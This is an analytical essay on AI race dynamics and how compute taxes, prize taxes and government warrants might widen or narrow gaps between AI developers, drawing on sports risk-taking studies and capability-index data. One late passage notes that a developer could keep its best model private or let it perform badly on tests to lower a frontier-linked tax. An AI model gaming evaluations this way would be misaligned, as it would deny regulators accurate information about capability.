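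Babington and colleagues' skiing data provide another hint that competitors with little chance of winning don't gamble. When the superstar Maier competed in men's downhill races, the share of skiers who failed to finish fell by about 5 percentage points among lower-ranked skiers and by about 8 among unranked ones. If these skiers had responded to him by trying faster and more dangerous lines, they would have crashed or missed gates more often. His best rivals finished about as often whether or not he competed.

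### Drivers with rivals close behind

Results from motor racing suggest that having a rival close behind in the season's rankings can make a driver more likely to crash. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) used results from 1990 to 2003 in the top series of NASCAR, the American stock car racing organization. They estimated how a driver's chance of crashing depended on the number of competitors close enough in the rankings to overtake the driver or be overtaken.

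Racing drivers crashed more often when rivals ranked just below them threatened their positions. Rivals ranked just above them had a smaller effect. The effect of rivals below was strongest when the rankings changed little from race to race, which Bothner and colleagues attribute to drivers paying more attention to the competitors ranked next to them.

The weightlifters were cautious when rivals threatened to overtake them. One possible reason they differed from the drivers is that a lifter can protect a position with an easy lift, while a driver may have to block a rival or enter a corner faster. A leading AI developer could respond like the lifter if releasing a reliable product is enough to keep its customers, but it is closer to the driver if it must match every advance its rivals make.

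Formula One has a similar pattern. Greve, summarizing a 2018 study by Piezunka and colleagues, says that drivers of similar age collide especially often when they also have similar status. Collisions are also more common when the stakes are high, such as late in the season among highly ranked drivers. A collision can end the race for both drivers, so it resembles a shared disaster more than a failed lift does. But drivers of similar status probably spend more time near each other on the track, which could cause some of the extra collisions even if nobody drives more aggressively.

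How much risk competitors take can depend on who the opponent is as well as on the size of the gap. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) finds that American football teams make riskier decisions against traditional rivals than against other teams. In a laboratory experiment, people also took more risks when they competed face to face with a rival, partly because they were more physically aroused and more focused on gains. A tax would not reduce this hostility between rivals.

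*Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams that began the second stage of a contest ahead or behind. Unlike in some other studies, the trailing teams did not take the extra risks that theory predicts. The leading teams showed no sign of the expected extra effort or sabotage.

### From athletes to companies

The evidence suggests that trailing and closeness are both dangerous, but their effects are hard to separate because each depends on having a rival within reach. The weightlifters took the most risk when they were behind but could still catch up, and the drivers crashed most when others could catch them. A tax that brought a distant follower within reach of the leader could therefore lead the follower to take more risks. The leader could take more risks too, if it had to defend its position as a driver does.

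The effect is harder to predict if the tax helps a close follower draw level with the leader. The follower would have less ground to make up, which should make it more careful if it behaves like the weightlifters. But the leader would lose its lead, and the two would be more evenly matched, like the Formula One drivers who collide. None of these studies measures both changes in a single race between two competitors, so they can't show which would have the larger effect.

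There is some evidence that companies behave like athletes. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies in which mutual funds doing badly halfway through the year increased the volatility of their investments. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), Genakos suggests that a drug company behind in a patent race might start exploring riskier projects. That is a plausible extension of the weightlifting results, but the study did not test it.

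AI developers differ from athletes in ways that could make them either more or less careful. A company can have a board, safety staff and lawyers who slow down a risky decision, and it might lose customers after an accident. It also has months to think, rather than the fraction of a second a driver has. But a failed lift mostly affects the lifter, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race. A company that ignored that harm would have less reason to hold back than a lifter does.

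The direction of these effects probably carries over to companies better than the size of the effects does. It is reasonable to expect a developer that is slightly behind to be tempted by shortcuts, and to watch for them in its testing. But a government cannot use an extra 1.8 kg on a barbell, or a choice made for a £2 prize, to estimate how much danger a given tax would add or remove.

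## How the design of the tax decides which gap it narrows

The AI race has more than one gap. One developer may be slightly ahead of its closest rival, the top companies are ahead of a second group, and American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. A tax could narrow one of these gaps and leave another unchanged or widen it. Which of these happens depends on where the developers stand now and on what the government taxes.

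### Where the developers stand

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI set OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150), so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as topping the index. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that pace one point equals a little under a month of progress.

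The next table converts other developers' gaps into months. The Google score comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the rest are Epoch AI's scores for models released by mid-August.

| Developer | Model | Score | Record at the time | Gap in points | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 169 (October) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 162.5 (August) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
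| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 162.5 (August) | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 162.5 (August) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 162.5 (August) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 162.5 (August) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Comparing release dates gives similar answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after an OpenAI model first passed its score. For xAI's Grok 4.6, the delay was about 6.2 months. But the record score rose by about 11.5 points between June and November, twice the usual pace. If that pace continued, the same gap in points would equal half as many months.

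Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This counts an open model as caught up if it plausibly matches an older record. If it has to score higher than the record, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points would equal nearly seven months of progress at the long-run rate. The true gap may be larger, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily for public tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

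Newer figures are less complete. Argon is 8 points behind the November record, but users prefer another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Carbon came first in a late November ranking based on blind votes between anonymous answers. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, 22nd. The votes measure taste more than ability, and the differences are small. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would choose Carbon over Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. Still, the ranking suggests that Google and Meta may now be closer to the lead than their index scores imply.

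Two reports on China's AI gap with the US may conflict less than they seem to. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. But a percentage means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Kimi K3's score in August was also about 3% below the record, and that was a gap of more than four months.

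The two best developers are therefore about level. In August, Meta and xAI were at least as far behind them as the best Chinese developers were. An American tax could apply to Meta and xAI but not to Moonshot and Alibaba.

### What a tax on size would change

If Anthropic and OpenAI use similar amounts of compute, a tax on size costs them about the same and doesn't change the gap between them. It mainly changes the gap between those two and other developers.

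A tax that narrows the gap in compute narrows the gap in performance by less. Suppose performance rises with the square root of compute, as in the example in Jensen and colleagues' model. A developer with four times its rival's compute then has twice the performance. If a tax cut the compute advantage to twofold, the performance advantage would fall to 1.41 times. In a lottery contest, where each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance, the leader's chance would fall from 67% to 59%.

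In a hypothetical field, two tied leaders can each afford 400 units of compute, an American follower can afford 200, and a foreign follower that pays no American tax can afford 100. Budgets are fixed, and a unit costs $1 million before tax. The graduated tax is the one described at the start, which charges nothing on the first 100 units, 20% on the next 100 and 50% above that.

| Design | Each leader's compute | American follower's compute | Leader's performance relative to American follower | Leader's performance relative to foreign follower |
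|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 400 | 200 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Flat 20% tax | 333 | 167 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Graduated tax | 320 | 183 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| 50% tax on units above 200 only | 333 | 200 | 1.29 | 1.83 |

The leaders stay level with each other under every design. The flat tax narrows their gap with the foreign developer but not their gap with the American follower, and it brings the foreign developer closer to that follower. The graduated tax narrows both gaps. It narrows the gap with the American follower most when the threshold is just above that follower's size, because the follower then keeps all its compute.

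In models where the leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest rival, such a tax would do little immediate harm today because the leader has hardly any lead to lose. For the same reason, it would do little good among the leaders in models where catching up makes a laggard patient. A rising rate could still keep the race close by making it expensive for either leader to pull ahead by buying compute. The tax's other effects would come from making the second group competitive, which raises the risk in some models and lowers it in Polborn's.

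### The gap with untaxed foreign developers

Calero gives two reasons to plan for a slowdown even if China won't join one now. Attitudes may change enough to allow an international agreement, or the American lead may grow enough for the United States to act alone. In the second case, a national tax reduces that lead, and we can use the index to estimate roughly how fast.

Suppose American developers are 6 points ahead and both countries normally advance by 14 points a year. If a tax slowed American progress by a quarter, the lead would last about 21 months. If it halved American progress, the lead would last about 10 months. Some Chinese progress comes from copying American methods and models, so it would probably slow too, and the lead might last longer. The lead would be shorter if Chinese developers' own work sped up.

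Compute is much less evenly distributed than capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If that compute translated directly into research, a square-root rule would give American developers 2.7 times the performance of Chinese developers. A tax that removed a fifth of American compute would reduce that only to 2.4 times. The comparison is rough because chips in a country may serve foreign companies. But a sevenfold difference in compute has coincided with a capability lag of perhaps five months, which suggests that ideas spread easily between countries and that changing the compute gap would change the capability gap less than one might expect.

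A foreign country can also have many companies that might take the lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If a tax slowed the three American companies, closing the gap would not depend on any one Chinese company.

### Taxing runs, research or customer use

Whether the leader pays the most tax can depend on the tax base. Calero puts final training runs at about a tenth of a developer's research compute, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other work. He warns that this figure comes from one estimate for one company in one year, plus financial disclosures from smaller Chinese companies, and that the share could change.

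If the estimate is right, a 50% tax on final runs would raise the total cost of research compute by 5%, while the same rate on all research compute would raise it by 50%. A tax on final runs could also raise a follower's costs by a larger percentage than the leader's. Suppose the leader uses 10% of its research compute for final runs, while a follower that copies the leader's methods needs fewer experiments and uses 30%. The tax would raise the leader's costs by 5% and the follower's by 15%. The Chinese disclosures support the figure of about a tenth for smaller companies too, so this is only a possibility.

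The size of a training run is also a poor guide to which developer is ahead. Epoch AI includes estimates of training compute in its comparison of open and closed models, but labels the figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. The last column below applies a hypothetical tax of 0% on the first 10^25 operations, 20% on operations from there to 10^26, and 50% on any beyond that.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute, in operations | Index score | Average tax rate |
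|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 44% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 17% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.9 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 0% |

On these estimates, xAI would have paid a far higher rate than OpenAI for a model that scored lower, so the tax would have widened the gap between the two American companies. It would also have missed two Chinese models that scored within 4 points of GPT-5 using less than a tenth of its compute, though they were released months later and could draw on newer methods.

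A tax on yearly research compute might reverse the order of the two American companies' tax bills, making OpenAI's larger than xAI's, since OpenAI may have run many more experiments. Calero prefers this tax base because most algorithmic progress happens in that wider research, so limiting only the final training runs doesn't directly control it. He adds that some methods work only at large scale, so a limit on final runs would still slow discovery a little. Research compute is also a closer measure than final-run compute of how fast a company can improve its next model.

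Research compute is harder to define, though. A company might use its own AI to produce training data, or to run its finance department. Calero would count any compute the company controls, including services it buys, if the output helps its research. An uncooperative company could record experiments as customer use. Inspectors could estimate research compute by subtracting what customers actually used from all the compute the company owns, but the estimate would be rough. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hide more research within the error than one with few customers, so weak enforcement would probably favor the largest companies.

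The unit taxed also affects which gap narrows. Calero would count operations, including those in failed runs, because measures such as spending or chip hours are easier to manipulate and affect companies unevenly. A fixed charge on each operation reduces the advantage of a developer that pays less for chips, as in the earlier example, while a percentage tax on spending preserves it because both developers' costs rise in the same proportion.

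Calero also proposes a tax on customer use, with a higher rate for more capable systems. It is meant to slow job losses, and he would use it only if the most capable systems were the ones replacing workers. The higher rate would raise the leaders' prices relative to those of followers. But customers can switch to open-weight models and run them themselves, which limits how high the rate can go. If they did switch, the leaders would lose revenue that now pays for research, so the tax could narrow the gap between them and open-weight developers even though it wouldn't apply to research compute.

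### Thresholds, splits and mergers

Calero worries that company-level caps would constrain only the leaders and let followers catch up. The same worry applies to a tax with a high threshold, because a follower can expand without paying the tax until it nears the leaders' size. Companies then cluster just below the threshold.

The bunching has a limit if followers depend on the leaders for ideas. Calero points out that published research and other spillovers spread progress between companies, so limits on individual companies alone might not slow the field. But slower research by the leaders also leaves followers less to copy. A follower that mostly imitates might therefore slow down once it gets close to the leaders, though one with its own research program could pass them.

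A rising rate also rewards companies for splitting up. Under the graduated tax, a developer that uses 400 units of compute owes $120 million. If it split into two companies with 200 units each, they would owe $40 million in total, and four companies with 100 units each would owe nothing. Calero says the authorities would have to prevent such splits or add up compute across related companies. They would probably need to look at who directs the research and who shares the results, since partners can work together as closely as a parent company and its subsidiary without common ownership. A flat tax without an exemption creates no such incentive, because the total bill stays the same however a company divides itself.

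The schedule discourages mergers for the same reason. Two independent developers with 200 units each owe a total of $40 million, but they would owe $120 million if they merged. This could undermine safety, because merging is one way Armstrong and colleagues suggest rivals could stop racing. A government could exempt mergers that come with binding safety commitments, but this would create larger companies, which many supporters of the tax want to prevent.

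### Rates tied to the frontier

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as technology improves. A government could instead set each developer's rate by how far its best model trails the leading one, on the theory that the first company to reach a new level adds more danger than those that follow. Suppose the rate were 50% for the leader and fell by 5 percentage points for each index point behind. If the leading model scored 174, a developer whose best model scored 166 would pay 10%, and one that was 10 points behind would pay nothing.

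Of the designs here, only this one acts on the gap between two companies of equal size. If either moved ahead, its rival's rate would fall while its own stayed at 50%. In a step-by-step race like the one Aghion and colleagues describe, this tax would reduce the reward for breaking a tie. But it would also penalize catching up. If the developer at 166 improved to 170, its rate would rise from 10% to 30%. Followers might stop a few points short of the frontier, leaving the leaders with a safer lead than they would have under a tax on size.

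It is hard to decide who is ahead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch AI revises scores as it adds results, and by late October the two models' scores had risen to 169 and 166. Under the hypothetical schedule, that revision would have cut the rate for Fable 5.1 from 40% to 35%, even though the model had not changed.

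Two models can also have the same score even when one is probably better. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October, but Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that Astra is more capable at 72%. A tax bill that depended on a difference this uncertain would lead to constant appeals.

The leader also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A yearly assessment on one fixed date could miss most of that year's leaders, so the tax would need to track each company's position through the year. Companies would also have some reason to delay a release until after an assessment.

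A company could also keep its best model private or let it perform badly on the tests. Epoch AI needs at least four test results to score a model, and it can't score one that nobody outside the company can use. Delaying a public release might be good for safety, but if the company used the model internally to speed up its research, the tax would encourage the sort of secret racing that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A frontier-based rate would therefore need inspectors inside the companies.

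### What the revenue pays for

In the invented field, the graduated tax raises about $177 million, made up of $80 million from each leader and $17 million from the American follower. If the government spent $40 million of this on untaxed compute for the follower, the follower's total would rise from 183 units to 223. The leaders' performance relative to the follower, which the tax alone lowers from 1.41 to 1.32, would then fall to 1.20.

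If the government gave the follower compute worth the full $177 million, the follower would have 360 units and overtake both leaders. Every dollar collected would have gone back into compute, so the industry would return to its original 1,100 units, and the policy would change the firms' order without slowing the race. This is close to the fixed pool of resources in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where risk is higher when more firms share the pool.

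Restricting the grants to safety research would help only partly. A follower that already spent $40 million on safety could take a $40 million grant, use it to pay for the same work and move its own money to training. To prevent this, the government would have to require companies to spend more on safety than they did before, but previous spending is hard to verify when companies decide for themselves what counts as safety.

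If the tax revenue is spent outside the race, for example on retraining workers, only the tax itself narrows the gap. Paying every developer an equal amount would help the follower more in proportion to its budget. If $177 million were divided equally among the three American companies, each would receive $59 million, which is 15% of a leader's budget but nearly 30% of the follower's.

### Taxing the prize instead of the compute

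A tax on winnings works differently because a developer pays it only if it wins. In a lottery contest, each side's effort is proportional to the prize, so a tax of t multiplies both efforts by 1 − t. With a $100 prize and costs of $1 and $2 a unit, a 50% tax cuts the leader's effort from 22.2 units to 11.1 and the laggard's from 11.1 to 5.6, but the leader still wins two times out of three. In an all-pay contest, the same tax halves both sides' average effort and leaves the leader's chance of winning at 75%.

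This makes a prize tax attractive to anyone who wants a slower race but doesn't know whether a closer race is safer. A prize tax can slow the race without anyone having to identify a leader, while a compute tax with a rising rate changes both the speed of the race and each developer's odds of winning.

The tax's effect on the race depends on what developers can deduct. If the government taxes the prize at 50% but lets every developer deduct research costs in full, even when it loses, the tax halves both the expected winnings and the costs, so the best choice of effort stays the same. An ordinary profit tax might therefore slow the race much less than a tax on the prize alone.

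Partial deductions can also change the odds. An established company might be able to deduct all its research costs from the profits of its other businesses, while a start-up with the same costs has no profits to deduct them from. At a 50% rate, the established company gets half its research money back through lower taxes. In the extreme case where the start-up could never use its losses, the odds in an even lottery would become 2 to 1 in the established company's favor. Letting the start-up carry its losses forward would reduce this advantage, but those deductions are worth something only if the start-up later makes a profit.

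### How a prize tax could buy safety

A prize tax can also lower enmity, as the earlier example of a profit tax showed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, the winner's advantage over the loser is e. If the government takes a share t of that advantage, winning is worth 1 − te instead of 1, and enmity becomes

e(1 − t)/(1 − te)

A tax of t = 0.5 lowers enmity from e = 0.8 to 0.67. A leader that is 0.4 ahead then raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6, which cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 40%. The safety levels for the same lead at other values of e and t follow.

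| Enmity before the tax | No tax | 30% tax | 50% tax | 80% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At an enmity of 1, the tax has no effect because it proportionally reduces both what a developer could gain by cutting corners and what the developer would risk. When enmity is below 1, a developer that loses the race still keeps something of value that a disaster would destroy. The tax doesn't reduce that value, so that value becomes a larger share of what is at stake.

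For a company, that something could be its existing business. If the prize is worth three times the business, as in Gan's main scenario, a losing company has a quarter of what it would have had by winning, so its enmity is 0.75. For a start-up with nothing else to lose, enmity is 1. A prize tax should therefore restrain a company like Google or Meta, which has large profits from other products, more than a company whose whole value depends on winning. Owners' fear of being harmed in a catastrophe would lower enmity for both kinds of company.

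The laggard's enmity is what matters here, because the leader's caution is limited by what the laggard would do to overtake it. If the laggard is a start-up that has staked everything on the race, a prize tax may not make even a diversified leader safer.

A prize tax could offset some of the damage from a compute tax. With enmity at 0.8, a compute tax that cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the leader's safety from 0.5 to about 0.38. A prize tax of 62.5% would restore it to 0.5.

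When the two leaders are exactly level, however, no prize tax below 100% helps in this model, because the slightest edge still wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, which includes luck, solving the equations for two level developers gives each a safety of 2/(m·e), capped at 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. At m = 6 and e = 0.8, their safety is 0.42, and the 50% prize tax raises it to 0.5. So the tax could still help in a race as close as today's, as long as a small edge doesn't guarantee victory.

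### Whether developers would expect to pay

A prize tax affects the race only if developers expect the government to collect it years later. If a developer cares about average outcomes and thinks a 50% tax has a 40% chance of surviving, the tax affects its choices like a 20% tax. In the example with e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.53. A compute tax has less of this problem because the government collects it during the race.

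Developers have good reasons for doubt. Windfall Trust cites estimates that companies still shift around 40% of global corporate profits offshore, costing governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. American multinationals won their exemption from the minimum-tax agreement even after more than 140 countries had committed to it. Windfall Trust answers that democracies can change direction quickly, so the politics may improve. That is a fair reply to doubts that such a tax could ever pass, but it also gives developers reason to think a later government would repeal it.

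The size of the prize makes this worse. A government might hesitate to tax a company that its military and economy depended on, especially if a foreign rival was close behind. A winner whose system was far more capable than anything the government had might be able to refuse to pay. Part of the prize may also be power or prestige, which a tax on money doesn't reduce. The tax is therefore least believable in a race for superintelligence, where slowing the race would matter most.

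But governments also have a reason to collect the tax. Once the race is over, the winner has already done the research, so a heavy tax on its profits would raise money without discouraging that work. Developers might even expect a higher rate than the law had promised. That expectation would slow the race too, though it could push companies to move abroad before they won.

The government could avoid waiting by taking shares in each company at the start. If it took half the shares, it would own half of the existing business and bear half of the research costs, as well as receiving half of the prize. As with full deductions, this would leave the private owners' incentive to race unchanged, unless the government used its votes to slow the company down.

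Warrants would be closer to a prize tax. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it pays only if the company gains value. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion now, and would be worth $4 trillion if it won the race and still $1 trillion if it lost. Warrants that gave the government half of any gain would leave the owners with $2.5 trillion after a win and $1 trillion after a loss. If a disaster would leave the owners with nothing, the warrants would reduce enmity from 0.75 to 0.6. A later government could still give the warrants up, but surrendering an asset it already owned would probably be harder to do quietly than failing to collect a tax.
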